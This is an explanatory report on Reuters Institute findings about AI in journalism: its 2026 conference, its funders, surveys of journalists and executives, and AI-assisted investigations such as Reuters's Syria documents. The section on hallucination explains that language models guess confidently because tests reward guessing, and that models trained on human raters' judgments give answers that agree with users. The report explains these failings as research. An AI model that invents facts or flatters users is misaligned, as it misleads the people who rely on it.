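# What the Reuters Institute has reported about AI in newsrooms and fact-checking

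## The Reuters Institute and its 2026 conference on AI and news

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism is a research centre at the University of Oxford. It studies journalism and the news business around the world, brings mid-career journalists to Oxford on fellowships, and runs off-the-record programmes for editors and executives. It has studied artificial intelligence (AI) since 2016. Much of that work now concerns generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. Journalists use it to search large collections of documents and draft summaries, and some of their readers now ask chatbots about the news. Fact-checkers use it to find claims worth checking, and they also have to deal with pictures and videos fabricated with it. In March 2026 the Institute held a one-day conference on AI and news, and its journalists published an article summarising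 the day.

### The Institute and its funders

The Reuters Institute is part of Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations and answers to the head of that department and a steering committee. It has historical and financial ties to Reuters, a commercial news agency owned by Thomson Reuters that sells news reports to other media, but it has no part in producing the agency's news. The Institute opened in November 2006 and grew out of the Reuters Fellowship Programme, which began at Oxford more than 40 years ago, according to a background note in the Reuters Institute's *Google News Initiative, YouTube and Oxford University agree to extension of support*.

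The Reuters Institute's core funding comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the company's corporate foundation, which has given £8.1 million since 2006 and is the only funder with a role in governance. The Institute publishes its funders' contributions in bands. In the academic year 2024–25, when turnover was about £3.9 million, the Foundation gave between £200,000 and £500,000, and Reuters itself gave £10,000 or less. The largest funder that year was the Google News Initiative, through which Google supports journalism, and it was the only one to give more than £1 million. YouTube, which Google owns, gave another £200,000 to £500,000. Based on these figures, Google and YouTube together accounted for at least roughly 30% of turnover.

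Google is the main sponsor of the Institute's best-known publication, the Digital News Report. The report is a yearly online survey whose fifteenth edition drew on almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*, from Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations. The Reuters Institute says the latest one-year extension of the Google and YouTube grant, to August 2026, is worth $2.07 million. The Institute's work on AI, by contrast, started with seed money from Reuters, and the Thomson Reuters Foundation is a partner in one series of AI events, according to the Institute's page on that work.

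Google also makes the Gemini chatbot and the machine-written summaries that appear above its search results, and the Institute's researchers study both. That is a reason to check how they reached a finding, particularly one that is convenient for Google, but it is not evidence of a slant. The Institute's constitution commits it to impartial scholarship, and the conference gave critics of the technology companies plenty of opportunity to speak.

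### The conference and the article about it

The conference took place on 17 March 2026 and was the second of its kind, after one in March 2025. In-person attendance was by invitation, but anyone could register to watch online, and more than 3,000 people registered. The Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026), written by Institute journalists Marina Adami, Gretel Kahn and Eduardo Suárez, reports on the conference and came out the next day, 18 March. That publication date appears on a copy of the Institute's home page from 20 March, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Reuters* entry.

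There were four panels and a closing conversation:

- How newsrooms cover AI, with Joanna Kao (Pulitzer Center), Niamh McIntyre (Bureau of Investigative Journalism) and Akshat Rathi (Bloomberg).
- How investigative journalists use AI, with Elfredah Kevin-Alerechi (The Colonist Report, a small Nigerian newsroom), Ryan McNeill (Reuters) and Sondre Ulvund Solstad (The Economist).
- How AI is transforming fact-checking, with Clara Jiménez Cruz (Maldita, Spain), Tai Nalon (Aos Fatos, Brazil) and Chris Morris (Full Fact, Britain).
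- AI and society, with Keegan McBride (Tony Blair Institute), Max Kasy (University of Oxford), Natali Helberger (University of Amsterdam) and Carina Prunkl (University of Oxford).
- A closing conversation with Chris Moran (the Guardian) and Ekaterina Hertog (University of Oxford).

Two of the Institute's researchers also gave short talks between the panels. Felix Simon presented a survey of the public in six countries, and Richard Fletcher presented a survey of journalists in the United Kingdom. The Institute scheduled fifteen minutes for each talk and an hour for each panel, according to its event page. Adami, Kahn and Suárez summarised the panels in their article but left the two talks, which were the parts of the day based on systematic data, to separate pages.

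The report describes what invited speakers said. It is not a study, since nobody drew a sample or set out to test the speakers' statements. Most of the journalists and fact-checkers described the work of their own organisations, which they know well and have some interest in presenting favourably. The few figures about misinformation come from one speaker, Nalon, and concern Brazil. Suárez, one of the three authors, chaired the fact-checking panel he helped write up.

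The choice of speakers matters too. According to the event page, the panel was to discuss whether AI is "turbo-charging misinformation" or whether such worries are greatly exaggerated. The speakers were the leaders of three fact-checking organisations, and all three described generative AI as a watershed. They may be right, but people whose job is to look for falsehoods will see a great many of them. A panel with a sceptical researcher might have gone differently, though the further reading under that part of the article includes an essay arguing that AI's effect on elections may be overblown.

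An editor's note at the foot of the article corrects an earlier version, which had credited a quotation from Kevin-Alerechi to McNeill. The correction matters because a remark about what AI makes possible has a different meaning coming from the founder of a small newsroom with few resources than from an editor at one of the largest news agencies in the world. The editors did not specify which quotation they had reattributed, so anyone working from an early copy would need to compare it with the current one.

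The article is useful within those limits, because the speakers are named and on the record, and readers can check the wording against the panel recordings the Institute has put online. iMEdD's *AI and the Future of News*, a summary from a Greek journalism non-profit, gives much the same account of the main points, although its writers may have relied on the Institute's version. The Institute publishes its research in other forms, which Fletcher, its director of research, lists in *Richard Fletcher on the Reuters Institute's research in 2024-25* as factsheets, reports, peer-reviewed journal articles and books.

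### How a language model writes, and why it gets facts wrong

Most of the tools that the speakers discussed depend on a large language model (LLM), which has learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next word. Given the beginning of a passage, the model computes a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the passage, and repeats this until the answer is complete. AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini answer questions this way. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce a different answer each time. At the first conference, Andrew Strait, formerly of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, said that a hundred identical queries would produce a hundred slightly different versions (Reuters Institute, *AI and the Future of News 2025*, 2025).

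A model that predicts words well will write fluently, but not necessarily truthfully. A plausible false statement from an LLM is usually called a hallucination. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, traces the problem to the kinds of pattern that text contains. Spelling and punctuation follow rules that recur in millions of sentences, so a large model rarely gets them wrong. But a person's birthday follows no rule, so if the date appears once or never in the training text, the model has nothing to infer it from. It can still produce a date, because a date normally comes next in such a sentence. In the research paper behind that account, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew it. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all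 wrong.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that the rate at which a language model writes false statements is at least about twice its error rate when sorting an equal mix of true statements and plausible false ones. The model sorts by counting a statement as true if it gives that statement a probability above a certain threshold. The result requires that false alternatives far outnumber true ones, as with birthdays, where each right date has 364 wrong ones, and that the model's probabilities be reasonably well calibrated. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from this first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in the training text is true.

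News is full of facts of this kind, such as a councillor's age or the date of a court hearing in a small town. A model working from memory will therefore probably do worse on local and recent news than on a fact like the capital of France.

Later stages of training ought to teach a model to admit ignorance, and to some extent they do. But developers compare models on tests that mostly give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that scoring a guess can only help. OpenAI gives figures for two of its models from 2025 on a test of short factual questions:

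| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

If only right answers count, o4-mini ranks slightly ahead. But a journalist would much prefer the other model, since an editor can work around a missing answer more easily than a confident false one.

OpenAI maintains that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. But *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), a paper on how reliable LLMs seem to their users, cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no LLM can be free of hallucination on all inputs. The disagreement seems to be partly about definitions, since the proof counts any mismatch with the correct answer as a hallucination, presumably including "I don't know." The SHS paper also attributes some errors to training models on the judgments of human raters, who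 tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, and journalists often paste in the document they want summarised. Both steps give the model better material, but it still composes the answer by prediction, and Kalai and colleagues state that their analysis covers systems that search. They also distinguish errors that contradict the outside world from errors that contradict the user's prompt. A summary that reverses an article's meaning would be the second kind. Some newsrooms avoid the risk by not using a model to write at all. Jazmín Acuña of El Surtidor, a Paraguayan news outlet, told the 2025 conference about a chatbot on women jailed for drug crimes whose answers consisted entirely of words from interviews with the women.

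### What fact-checking organisations do

The panel used "fact-checking" to mean checking claims already in public circulation, rather than the checks careful newsrooms make on their own stories before publishing them. A fact-checking organisation takes a claim, such as a minister's statistic or a TikTok video, tries to find out where it came from and whether the evidence supports it, and publishes a verdict with that evidence. Maldita, Aos Fatos and Full Fact all do this and also build software. Jiménez Cruz, who runs Maldita, also chairs the European Fact-Checking Standards Network.

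These organisations are small relative to the problem. Full Fact, a charity, had a total income of £2.9 million in 2024, according to *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m* (Tobitt, 2026) in the trade publication Press Gazette. More than £1 million of it came from Google, directly or through funds that Google supports, and Google has since withdrawn that support. Aos Fatos checked 619 claims in 2025, fewer than two a day.

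Fact-checkers have to choose which claims to investigate, and they favour those that are spreading, could do harm and can be checked. During the 2024 British election, according to iMEdD, Full Fact used BERT, a Google language model, to filter claims by topic and keyword and pick out the most important ones. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it means that the claims on a fact-checker's list are not a representative sample of what people see online.

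### The kinds of evidence

The Institute's work on AI, and the outside work it draws on, uses several kinds of evidence. A survey can show how common a practice or opinion is among the people it represents, but it relies on their own descriptions. A case account, such as an investigative reporter's description of one project, can show that a method worked at least once and how, but people seldom volunteer to discuss failed projects on a panel. Interviews can bring out the reasons behind a decision. In the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, 20 media managers explain how they are changing their workflows, though their answers cannot establish what most newsrooms do. A fact-checking organisation's tally can show how the mix of claims it chose to check has changed from year to year. Just before the 2024 European elections, the Reuters Institute put questions about the vote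 to three popular chatbots. Such a test can show how often particular products answered particular questions correctly at that time, but the results go out of date when the companies replace the models.

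## Surveys of journalists and news executives

The survey that Fletcher presented at the conference is the Institute's best evidence on how many journalists use AI and what they use it for. *AI Adoption by UK Journalists and their Newsrooms* (Thurman, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Fletcher, 2025) reports the answers of 1,004 British journalists. It came out in November 2025, but the journalists answered between late August and early November 2024. The British figures below therefore describe newsrooms about two years after the launch of ChatGPT, and they were some 16 months old when Fletcher gave the talk.

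The Institute also polls senior news executives every year. Its January 2026 poll is more recent than the British survey, but it covers executives' expectations rather than journalists' accounts of their own work. Companies that sell services to the media also surveyed journalists and managers in 2026. Their figures are the newest, but most of these companies disclose less about how they found their respondents.

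### How the researchers found 1,004 British journalists

Britain has no register of journalists, so Neil Thurman and Sina Thäsler-Kordonouri, who ran the survey, started from Roxhill, a commercial database of journalists' contact details. After they removed duplicates and shared addresses, such as those of news desks, they had 40,040 names, including several thousand people who work abroad for British publications. Using census and employment figures, they estimate that there are about 68,000 such journalists, so the list covers roughly 59% of them. They picked 18,263 names at random and sent each person up to ten emails. They also looked respondents up online and kept only those who earned at least half their income from journalism or worked at it for at least 18 hours a week.

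The final 1,004 respondents are 5.5% of the people on the mailing list. The true response rate is higher, because a quarter to a third of the emails in a typical round never arrived, but it is still low. The low response rate matters more than the margin of error, which is 3 percentage points for questions that everyone answered and up to 6 for some others. The margin of error accounts only for random variation in which names were drawn, not for the possibility that journalists who complete a survey about AI differ from those who do not. The researchers also excluded anyone who gave up before the first question about personal use of AI, which came almost halfway through, and this may have removed some people with little interest in the subject.

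The sample is also older and more male than the profession. In the survey, 43% of respondents were 50 or over and 55% were men, compared with 30% and 48% of journalists and editors in the 2021 census of England and Wales. These differences probably have little effect on the survey's estimate of AI use. Younger journalists use AI more, and men use it somewhat more than women, so the two errors partly cancel out. Reweighting the published figures to match the census ages raises the share of weekly users by only one or two points. The census does not record interest in AI, so the same correction can't be made for that.

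Fletcher and the Institute did not help draw the sample or collect the data, and they worked from an anonymised file. The report lists LMU Munich and City St George's, University of London, as its supporters and the Thomson Reuters Foundation as a funder of the wider project. It does not list Google as a funder.

### What the journalists used AI for

Thurman and colleagues defined AI broadly, as "the automation of tasks or decisions that would previously have required human intelligence", and displayed this definition prominently to respondents. It included rule-based automation and machine learning among the techniques. A journalist who dictates into transcription software, or whose word processor corrects grammar, could reasonably count as an AI user without ever having opened a chatbot, so the results do not measure how many journalists use generative AI.

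Respondents then saw a list of 31 tasks and said how often they worked with AI on each. On that basis 56% used AI for at least one task every week, 27% used it less often, and 16% had never used it. These are the five tasks for which daily use was most common:

| Task | Use AI for it at least monthly | Use AI for it daily |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar checking and copy-editing | 30% | 14% |
| Transcription and captioning | 49% | 8% |
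| Translation | 33% | 5% |
| Story research | 22% | 4% |
| Writing parts of articles, such as headlines | 16% | 4% |

Far more journalists use AI for transcription each month than for any other task, but grammar checking is the most common daily use. This is probably because reporters need transcripts only after interviews but can check the grammar of everything they write. Thurman and colleagues suggest that tasks like these come first because AI's errors matter less there than in reporting. Reporters can also check a doubtful line in a transcript against the recording, whereas an invented fact in a research summary may have no obvious source to check.

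Still, some journalists used AI for work closer to the reporting itself. At least once a month, 16% used it to come up with ideas, 12% for verification and 10% to write first drafts. Fewer used it to make still images (6%), audio (4%) or video (2%). The verification figure is hard to interpret because the questionnaire combined fact-checking, verification and assessing sources in one item. A journalist who tests a photograph for manipulation and one who asks a chatbot whether a statistic is right could both have ticked it, though the second practice is much riskier.

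The researchers also asked which uses of AI journalists had seen at their main outlet, apart from their own. Story research ranked fourth among the tasks journalists did themselves with AI but eighth among those they had noticed at work. Thurman and colleagues suggest that some people may be uncomfortable telling colleagues about using AI this way. Another possible explanation is that research is solitary work, so colleagues are less likely to notice someone using a chatbot for it than a shared transcription service.

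### Why a general question found less use

Before showing the list, the questionnaire had asked simply how often respondents worked with AI in their journalism. The answers were quite different:

| How often | General question | At least one of 31 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 11% | 27% |
| 1–4 times a week | 23% | 29% |
| 1–3 times a month | 16% | 16% |
| Less than once a month | 15% | 11% |
| Never | 36% | 16% |

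On the general question, only 34% were weekly users, and the number who had never used AI was more than twice as high as on the task list. Thurman and colleagues think the list jogged people's memories. Many journalists probably do not think of transcription or spell-checking software as AI until they see those tasks listed. If so, the higher figure for use is closer to the truth, at least under the survey's broad definition of AI. But a long list can also inflate an estimate. Respondents count as users if they tick any one of the 31 tasks, so a single careless tick can turn a non-user into a user, while a careless "never" does not change the result for someone who ticked several other tasks.

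The comparisons by age and gender come from the general question. On that question, 36% of men and 30% of women use AI at least weekly, as do 42% of journalists under 30 and 29% of those aged 50 and over. The overall figure comparable with these is 34%, not the headline 56%.

Some of these gaps are also uncertain. The survey had only 82 respondents under 30, so their 42% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The six-point difference between men and women is about the largest that chance alone would usually produce in samples of this size. The gap between business journalists (43% weekly) and lifestyle journalists (21%) is wider and easier to explain, because business reporters handle more data and work to tighter deadlines. Freelancers and staff did not differ significantly after adjustment for age and gender, perhaps because journalists no longer need an employer's budget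 to use the best-known tools.

### Whether AI relieves journalists of routine work

In the survey, 59% of journalists who used AI every day said they worked on low-level tasks too often, compared with 37% of those who said they never used it. This does not support the common argument that AI will take over drudgery and leave reporters more time for interviews and investigations.

| Use of AI | Too little low-level work | About right | Too much |
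|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 3% | 38% | 59% |
| 1–4 times a week | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| 1–3 times a month | 7% | 45% | 48% |
| Less than once a month | 10% | 54% | 36% |
| Never | 8% | 55% | 37% |

Thurman and colleagues offer two explanations. AI may create new chores, such as writing prompts, cleaning data and checking its output. Or journalists who already have too much routine work may be turning to AI to get through it.

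Researchers cannot tell from a survey taken at one time whether AI gave journalists more low-level work or whether journalists who already had too much of it were more likely to take up AI. Suppose, as an invented example, that 37% of all journalists complained of too much low-level work before anyone had AI, and that AI then made things worse by adding new chores, which raised the figure among daily users to 59%. Now suppose instead that 70% of the future daily users complained beforehand and took up AI for that reason, and that it helped, lowering the figure to 59%. A survey in autumn 2024 would find 59% among daily users and 37% among non-users in both cases. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to question the same journalists before and after they started using AI, or give the tools to a randomly chosen half of a newsroom and compare the halves.

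Two details of the survey make the second explanation a little more plausible. The question gave data cleaning and transcription as examples of low-level tasks, and transcription is also the most common use of AI. A journalist who transcribes many interviews therefore has a reason both to complain about low-level tasks and to use AI, whatever effect the software has.

Daily AI users were hardly more likely than non-users to say they did too little complex and creative work (31% against 29%), but about twice as likely to say they did too much (13% against 6%). People who report too much of both kinds of work may simply be overworked. Journalists who produce work in five or more formats, such as text, video and graphics, are more likely to use AI than those who work in one, and they may have more to do in general. But the differences between daily users and non-users are small, and only 96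 daily users answered the question.

Another complication is that the comparison sorts journalists by their answers to the general question. About 36% of respondents answered "never" to that question, but only 16% answered "never" to every item in the task list, so perhaps half of the "non-users" in the table had used AI for something. The table therefore compares people who think of themselves as regular users of AI with people who don't.

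### Attitudes, integration and training

Among British journalists, 62% saw AI as a large or very large threat to journalism, and 15% saw it as a large or very large opportunity. The researchers asked about threat and opportunity separately, so respondents could choose both, and 5% did. The survey also found that 29% saw neither a large threat nor a large opportunity. Sixty percent were extremely concerned about AI's effect on public trust in journalism, and 57% about its effect on accuracy.

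Daily users were much less pessimistic: 45% saw a large opportunity and 48% a large threat. Among those who said they never used AI, the figures were 5% and 68%. Thurman and colleagues take this as a sign that using AI shapes attitudes to it. It may, but their caution about routine work also applies here, because people who like AI are more likely to start using it. Journalists who did best on a six-question quiz about AI were more likely than those who did worst to see a large opportunity (24% against 7%), but they were also somewhat more concerned about AI's ethical consequences.

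Of the journalists with authority over their organisation's long-term strategy, 34% saw a large opportunity in AI, compared with 10% of those with limited editorial responsibility. The senior group was also three times as likely to use AI daily. Surveys of editors and executives therefore draw on the part of the profession most favourable to AI, and their respondents may have a more positive picture of its use than the reporters who work for them.

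Excluding the fifth of respondents who did not know, 60% said their newsroom had integrated AI to some extent, with 45% calling the integration limited, 11% moderate, 3% extensive and 1% full. With the "don't knows" included, about 48% of journalists reported some integration. These are percentages of journalists rather than newsrooms, so a large newsroom with many respondents counts for more than a small one. Thurman and colleagues think the share of newsrooms with some integration is probably above half, but they do not claim to know it is 60%.

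Only 32% of the journalists surveyed said their outlet provided AI training. The figure was 50% in outlets that belong to a larger group and 14% in independent ones, which may be because training costs money. At the same time, the share of journalists who expected their outlet to use more AI exceeded the share who expected it to use less by 63 percentage points.

### Surveys of journalists from 2026

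Newer surveys suggest that AI use has grown since then, though it is difficult to say by how much. Cision, which sells software to public relations teams, surveyed 1,899 journalists in 19 markets in January and February 2026, according to RBR's *Shrinking Newsrooms Push Journalists Deeper Into AI Adoption* (2026). Abramo (2026) presents the results on Cision's behalf in *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches*. In the survey, 21% of journalists did not use AI tools, down from 33% a year earlier. BriefGlance's *Journalism's New Paradox* (2026) reports that Muck Rack, a similar company, surveyed nearly 900 journalists and found that 82% used AI. In Australia, Medianet (2026) found that 54% of journalists personally used generative AI in their work, up from 37% in 2024.

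| Survey | When | What it asked about | Do not use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, general question | Aug–Nov 2024 | AI, broadly defined | 36% |
| UK, list of tasks | Aug–Nov 2024 | AI for any of 31 tasks | 16% |
| Cision, 19 markets | Jan–Feb 2026 | AI tools | 21% |
| Muck Rack | Published Mar 2026 | AI tools | 18% |
| Medianet, Australia | Published 2026 | Generative AI | 46% |

The British general question is a better comparison for the commercial surveys than the task list, because it is closer to asking whether people use AI tools. On that comparison, the newer figures suggest a substantial rise in use. Comparing them with the task list would imply that journalists used AI slightly less in 2026 than in 2024, which is very unlikely. However, the surveys cover different countries, and the British answers differed by 20 points depending on how the researchers asked, so wording alone could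 explain a difference of that size between two surveys.

The changes within each survey are better evidence of growth. The share of journalists not using AI fell by 12 percentage points in a year in Cision's survey, and the share using it rose by 17 points from 2024 in Medianet's. If each company asked similar questions of similar groups of journalists both times, the flaws in its method should affect both figures and partly cancel out. This would not hold if journalists who use AI had become more willing to answer surveys about it, but there is no particular reason to think they have.

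Journalists may also be changing how they use AI. In Cision's survey, the most common use was brainstorming angles and interview questions (48%), followed by research and fact-checking (43%) and transcribing or summarising interviews (41%). In Medianet's, it was summarising documents (50%), followed by transcription (46%), background research (45%) and proofreading (39%). Medianet's percentages are presumably shares of the journalists who use AI, because it also reports that 66% use ChatGPT, more than the 54% who use any generative AI. In Britain in 2024, transcription was well ahead of research and brainstorming. The newer results suggest that journalists now use AI for more of the reporting process, but the surveys are not directly comparable, because the British one counted monthly use and Cision's categories combine tasks that the British one listed separately.

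Thurman and colleagues leave open whether journalists will become more positive about AI as they use it more. In Australia, Medianet's figures show that worry has so far risen along with use. The share of journalists concerned about AI's effect on the integrity or quality of journalism went from 79% in 2023 to 88% in 2024 and 93% in the 2026 report. So the relatively relaxed attitude of Britain's daily users in 2024 may reflect who took up AI early more than the effect of using it.

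One reason more journalists are using AI may be that they are overworked. In Cision's survey, 49% of journalists named shrinking budgets, staff cuts or growing workloads as a major challenge, up from 29%, according to RBR. RBR's headline presents shrinking newsrooms as the cause of AI adoption. But the two trends could have separate causes, and employers may also find it easier to cut staff when the remaining journalists have AI.

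### What news executives expected, and what has happened since

In January 2026 the Institute published *Trends and Predictions 2026*, Nic Newman's yearly survey of news leaders, with answers from 280 executives in 51 countries. In the survey, 38% were confident about the prospects for journalism in the year ahead. Three quarters expected AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, to have a large or very large effect on the news industry. On average, the executives expected their search engine traffic to fall by 43% over three years.

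Newman invited people because they held senior editorial, commercial or product jobs and helped to shape digital strategy. They are not a random sample of news executives, so a margin of error would be meaningless. Their answers are useful mainly because they decide what publishers invest in, and a manager who expects search traffic to collapse will act on that belief whether or not it is right. The previous year's survey, *Trends and Predictions 2025* (Newman and Cherubini, 2025), had 326 respondents and found that 74% were already concerned about losing search traffic.

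The Google News Initiative supports the survey, but Google probably didn't want a forecast that its search engine will send publishers far fewer readers. Publishers who want payment or protection from Google have a reason to emphasise the damage they expect, and readers can't tell from an anonymous average which executives had studied their own figures and which were guessing.

The forecast for search traffic runs until about the beginning of 2029, so it is too early to say whether it was right. A steady fall would be about 17% a year. One development since January fits the executives' reasoning. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that in the Institute's latest public survey, 38% of people across nine countries had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025. This growth does not necessarily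 mean an equal loss of visits, because some of these people may still use search engines and some click through to the sources.

*Future Newsrooms Study 2026* (Lambertini, MacLeod and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 448 news organisations in 86 countries between 19 March and 24 April 2026. The study came from FT Strategies, the Financial Times's consultancy, and WAN-IFRA, the World Association of News Publishers. Most respondents were editors or chief executives. 78% of newsrooms used AI for transcription and translation, but the work was fully agentic in only 10%. For every other kind of work in the survey, such as copy-editing, story planning and image creation, the fully agentic share was 4% or less.

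These results came only a few months after the executives' forecast and cover only part of it. Newman asked respondents about the effect on the whole industry, which would include readers using agents to fetch the news. A publisher could lose many visits that way even if it ran no agents itself. Within newsrooms, however, the change that three quarters of executives expected had barely begun by the spring. Lambertini and colleagues attribute the caution to the risk to an outlet's reputation, because a mistake in a draft or an image reaches the audience under the journalist's name, while transcription only supports the reporting.

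Their budget figures also temper the executives' pessimism. Over the previous 12 months, 38% of newsrooms had increased their editorial budgets, 35% had cut them, and the rest had left them unchanged. The industry is not healthy, but it is not shrinking everywhere. The difference between these figures and the executives' outlook may partly reflect the question, since people can be gloomy about journalism as a whole while doing reasonably well themselves.

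Training still looks scarce. In the 2026 study, 61% of newsrooms had no formal programme for teaching new skills. This can't be compared directly with the 32% in the British survey who said their outlet offered AI training, because the newer question covered all skills, including video, and the 61% seems to include newsrooms that train people informally when needed. Only 216 respondents answered a question about what was holding back wider use of AI; 61% of them named a lack of technical skills and 52% cultural resistance or scepticism. Reporters might have answered differently. The published answers list journalists' scepticism as a barrier but don't include concerns about accuracy, which most British journalists had in 2024.

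Lambertini and colleagues recommend putting AI specialists inside the newsroom. Of the newsrooms that had done so, 46% reported both high AI literacy and high use, a larger share than under any other arrangement. This comparison, too, was made at a single point in time, so newsrooms may have hired specialists because they already used AI heavily. FT Strategies also sells advice on AI strategy, so it has an interest in concluding that newsrooms need help. It recruited respondents by email, LinkedIn and direct invitation, and organisations already interested in changing their newsrooms were probably more likely to take part.

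In *Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms, new global survey finds*, published in partnership with FT Strategies, Mayhew (2026) reports that 43% of respondents expected advances in AI to reduce newsroom staff within three years. Mayhew calls this a majority, but it is less than half. Newsrooms most commonly judged AI's success by the time it saved, a measure that 42% of them used. Managers who measure only the hours saved will not know whether that time went into more reporting or a smaller payroll.

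## Investigations that relied on AI

The best evidence of how AI contributes to long investigations is accounts of individual projects, because surveys reveal little about it. Speakers at the 2026 conference described two such projects: a Reuters investigation into a mass grave in Syria and a Guardian study of how British MPs have talked about immigration. A third speaker, Elfredah Kevin-Alerechi, runs a small Nigerian newsroom that used AI to report on floods. In June 2026 the Institute published an account of how BBC Eye, the BBC's international investigations team, used AI agents to study Russian nationalists.

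All four projects ended in publication. Reuters's Syria coverage was also a finalist for an innovation award, and the Online News Association's entry for it, *Syria after Assad*, calls the work "unparalleled in scope, revelations and ingenuity". Failed projects rarely become public, so the record would look the same whether four out of five newsrooms or four out of forty got a story from a method.

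### Reuters and the Syrian security files

When Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, its security services left behind offices full of documents. Feras Dalatey, who covered Syria for Reuters, recalls in the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Investigating Syria after Assad* that the plan was to gather as much as possible before the authorities closed the buildings again. Reuters journalists in Damascus, Beirut, Cairo, London and Toronto then used AI to turn 20,000 pages of photographed documents into searchable text, according to Reuters's account in Talking Biz News.

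McNeill told the conference that Reuters journalist Allison Martell built the tools that translated, indexed and searched these documents. In systems of this kind, software usually recognises the characters in each photograph, and then a model translates the Arabic. The program stores both versions with a link to the original picture, then indexes the words on each page. A reporter who reads no Arabic can type in a name and see every page where the software found it, and an Arabic-speaking colleague can check the originals.

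Each step can introduce errors. The software may misread a blurred photograph or a handwritten note, and a translation model may spell the same name in several ways. Professional editors also differ on spellings, and the officer at the centre of the Reuters story is Ismandar in one English-language newspaper and Ismander in another. A search for one spelling would miss the other unless the software allowed for variants.

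The finished investigation, which the Saudi-owned newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat republished as *Assad-era Plot to Hide Thousands of Syria's Dead*, found that the Assad government had dug up a mass grave at Qutayfah, near Damascus. Between February 2019 and April 2021, the government trucked thousands of bodies to a secret site in the desert near Dhumair, where Reuters counted at least 34 trenches totalling 2 kilometres. Colonel Mazen Ismandar, a budget manager in the military's medical services, ran the operation.

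The documents helped show Ismandar's role. His name appeared 73 times among thousands of papers from 2018 and 2019 that Reuters photographed in an abandoned military police office. Papers with his stamp recorded how guards took prisoners to one military hospital and, after the prisoners died, took their bodies to another for storage. But these papers do not mention mass graves.

A board member of the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation, first told Reuters about a possible grave at Dhumair, and a mechanic who had once repaired a truck there led reporters to it. The reporters interviewed 13 people with direct knowledge of the operation, analysed more than 500 satellite images and took thousands of photographs from drones and on the ground. A bulldozer operator's description of the trenches at Qutayfah matched the satellite images. Two forensic geologists said the darker, redder soil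 around the Dhumair trenches was what they would expect if someone had brought subsoil there from Qutayfah. One of the geologists works at the James Hutton Institute in Scotland, whose *How the Hutton's Centre for Forensic Soil Science contributed to the identification* credits the discovery to witnesses.

AI therefore seems to have played a smaller part than the Reuters Institute's conference article suggests. The article describes Martell's tools and then moves directly to the exposure of the plan. Reuters says only that the searchable documents "helped" its journalists reveal the grave and the men behind it. The story, as Asharq Al-Awsat printed it, doesn't mention AI. Without AI, Reuters could probably still have established that the grave existed, though it might have known less about the colonel.

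Going through the documents by hand would have been slow but possible. At a minute a page, one Arabic reader would need about 330 hours, or eight working weeks, to read 20,000 pages once. The index saves the most time after that first reading, because when a witness mentions a new name, a reporter can look it up in seconds instead of starting again from the first page.

The Syrian authorities have since secured the site and opened a criminal investigation, according to The New Arab's *Syria secures Assad-era mass grave, opens criminal investigation*. They plan to begin exhumations in 2027, which should test Reuters's estimate that tens of thousands of people could be buried there. Reuters based that estimate on witness accounts, the size of the site and the number of truck journeys. In a separate project on Assad's prisons, the German broadcaster NDR and the International Consortium of Investigative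 Journalists built software to process gigabytes of leaked photographs, and they explained how in a post on GIJN's site.

### The Guardian on a century of immigration debates

The Guardian used the record of House of Commons debates to examine whether the way MPs talk about immigration had changed, and whether recent debates could fairly be compared with those of the 1950s and 1960s. The project took two years and involved journalists, data scientists and researchers at University College London. Anna Vissens, the Guardian's head of data science, describes it in a conference abstract, *How the Guardian measured rhetorics toward immigration in Parliament* (Vissens, 2026).

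The team built its own classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to separate sentiment about immigration from general political anger. Ordinary sentiment software, which scores text as positive or negative, would not have been enough, because an MP who calls the government's treatment of refugees a disgrace is using negative language in support of immigrants.

Developers usually make a classifier by having people label some passages by hand and training a model to reproduce those labels from the wording. They then test it on labelled passages held back from training and, if it does well enough, run it on the whole collection. Labelling is the slow part, and Chris Moran told the conference that the Guardian team had used an LLM for it. Vissens is more guarded, saying the team experimented with LLMs to support labelling while checking whether they made it faster and more consistent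 without making it less reliable.

In this arrangement the LLM helps prepare the examples, and a purpose-built model does the measuring. One advantage is that the team can test one version of the model and run it on every speech, whereas a company may replace its chatbot halfway through a project. But a classifier trained on an LLM's labels will learn the LLM's mistakes. If the test passages also carry the LLM's labels, the test won't reveal those mistakes, so people need to label the test passages.

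Comparing decades is also difficult because English has changed. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of speeches about immigration were hostile in both the 1950s and the 2020s. A classifier that recognises 90% of hostile speeches in modern English but only 70% in 1950s English would label 21% of the 1950s speeches and 27% of the 2020s speeches as hostile, so readers would see a rise in hostility that never happened. An error that stays the same over time distorts a comparison much less, so a careful team would measure accuracy separately for each period.

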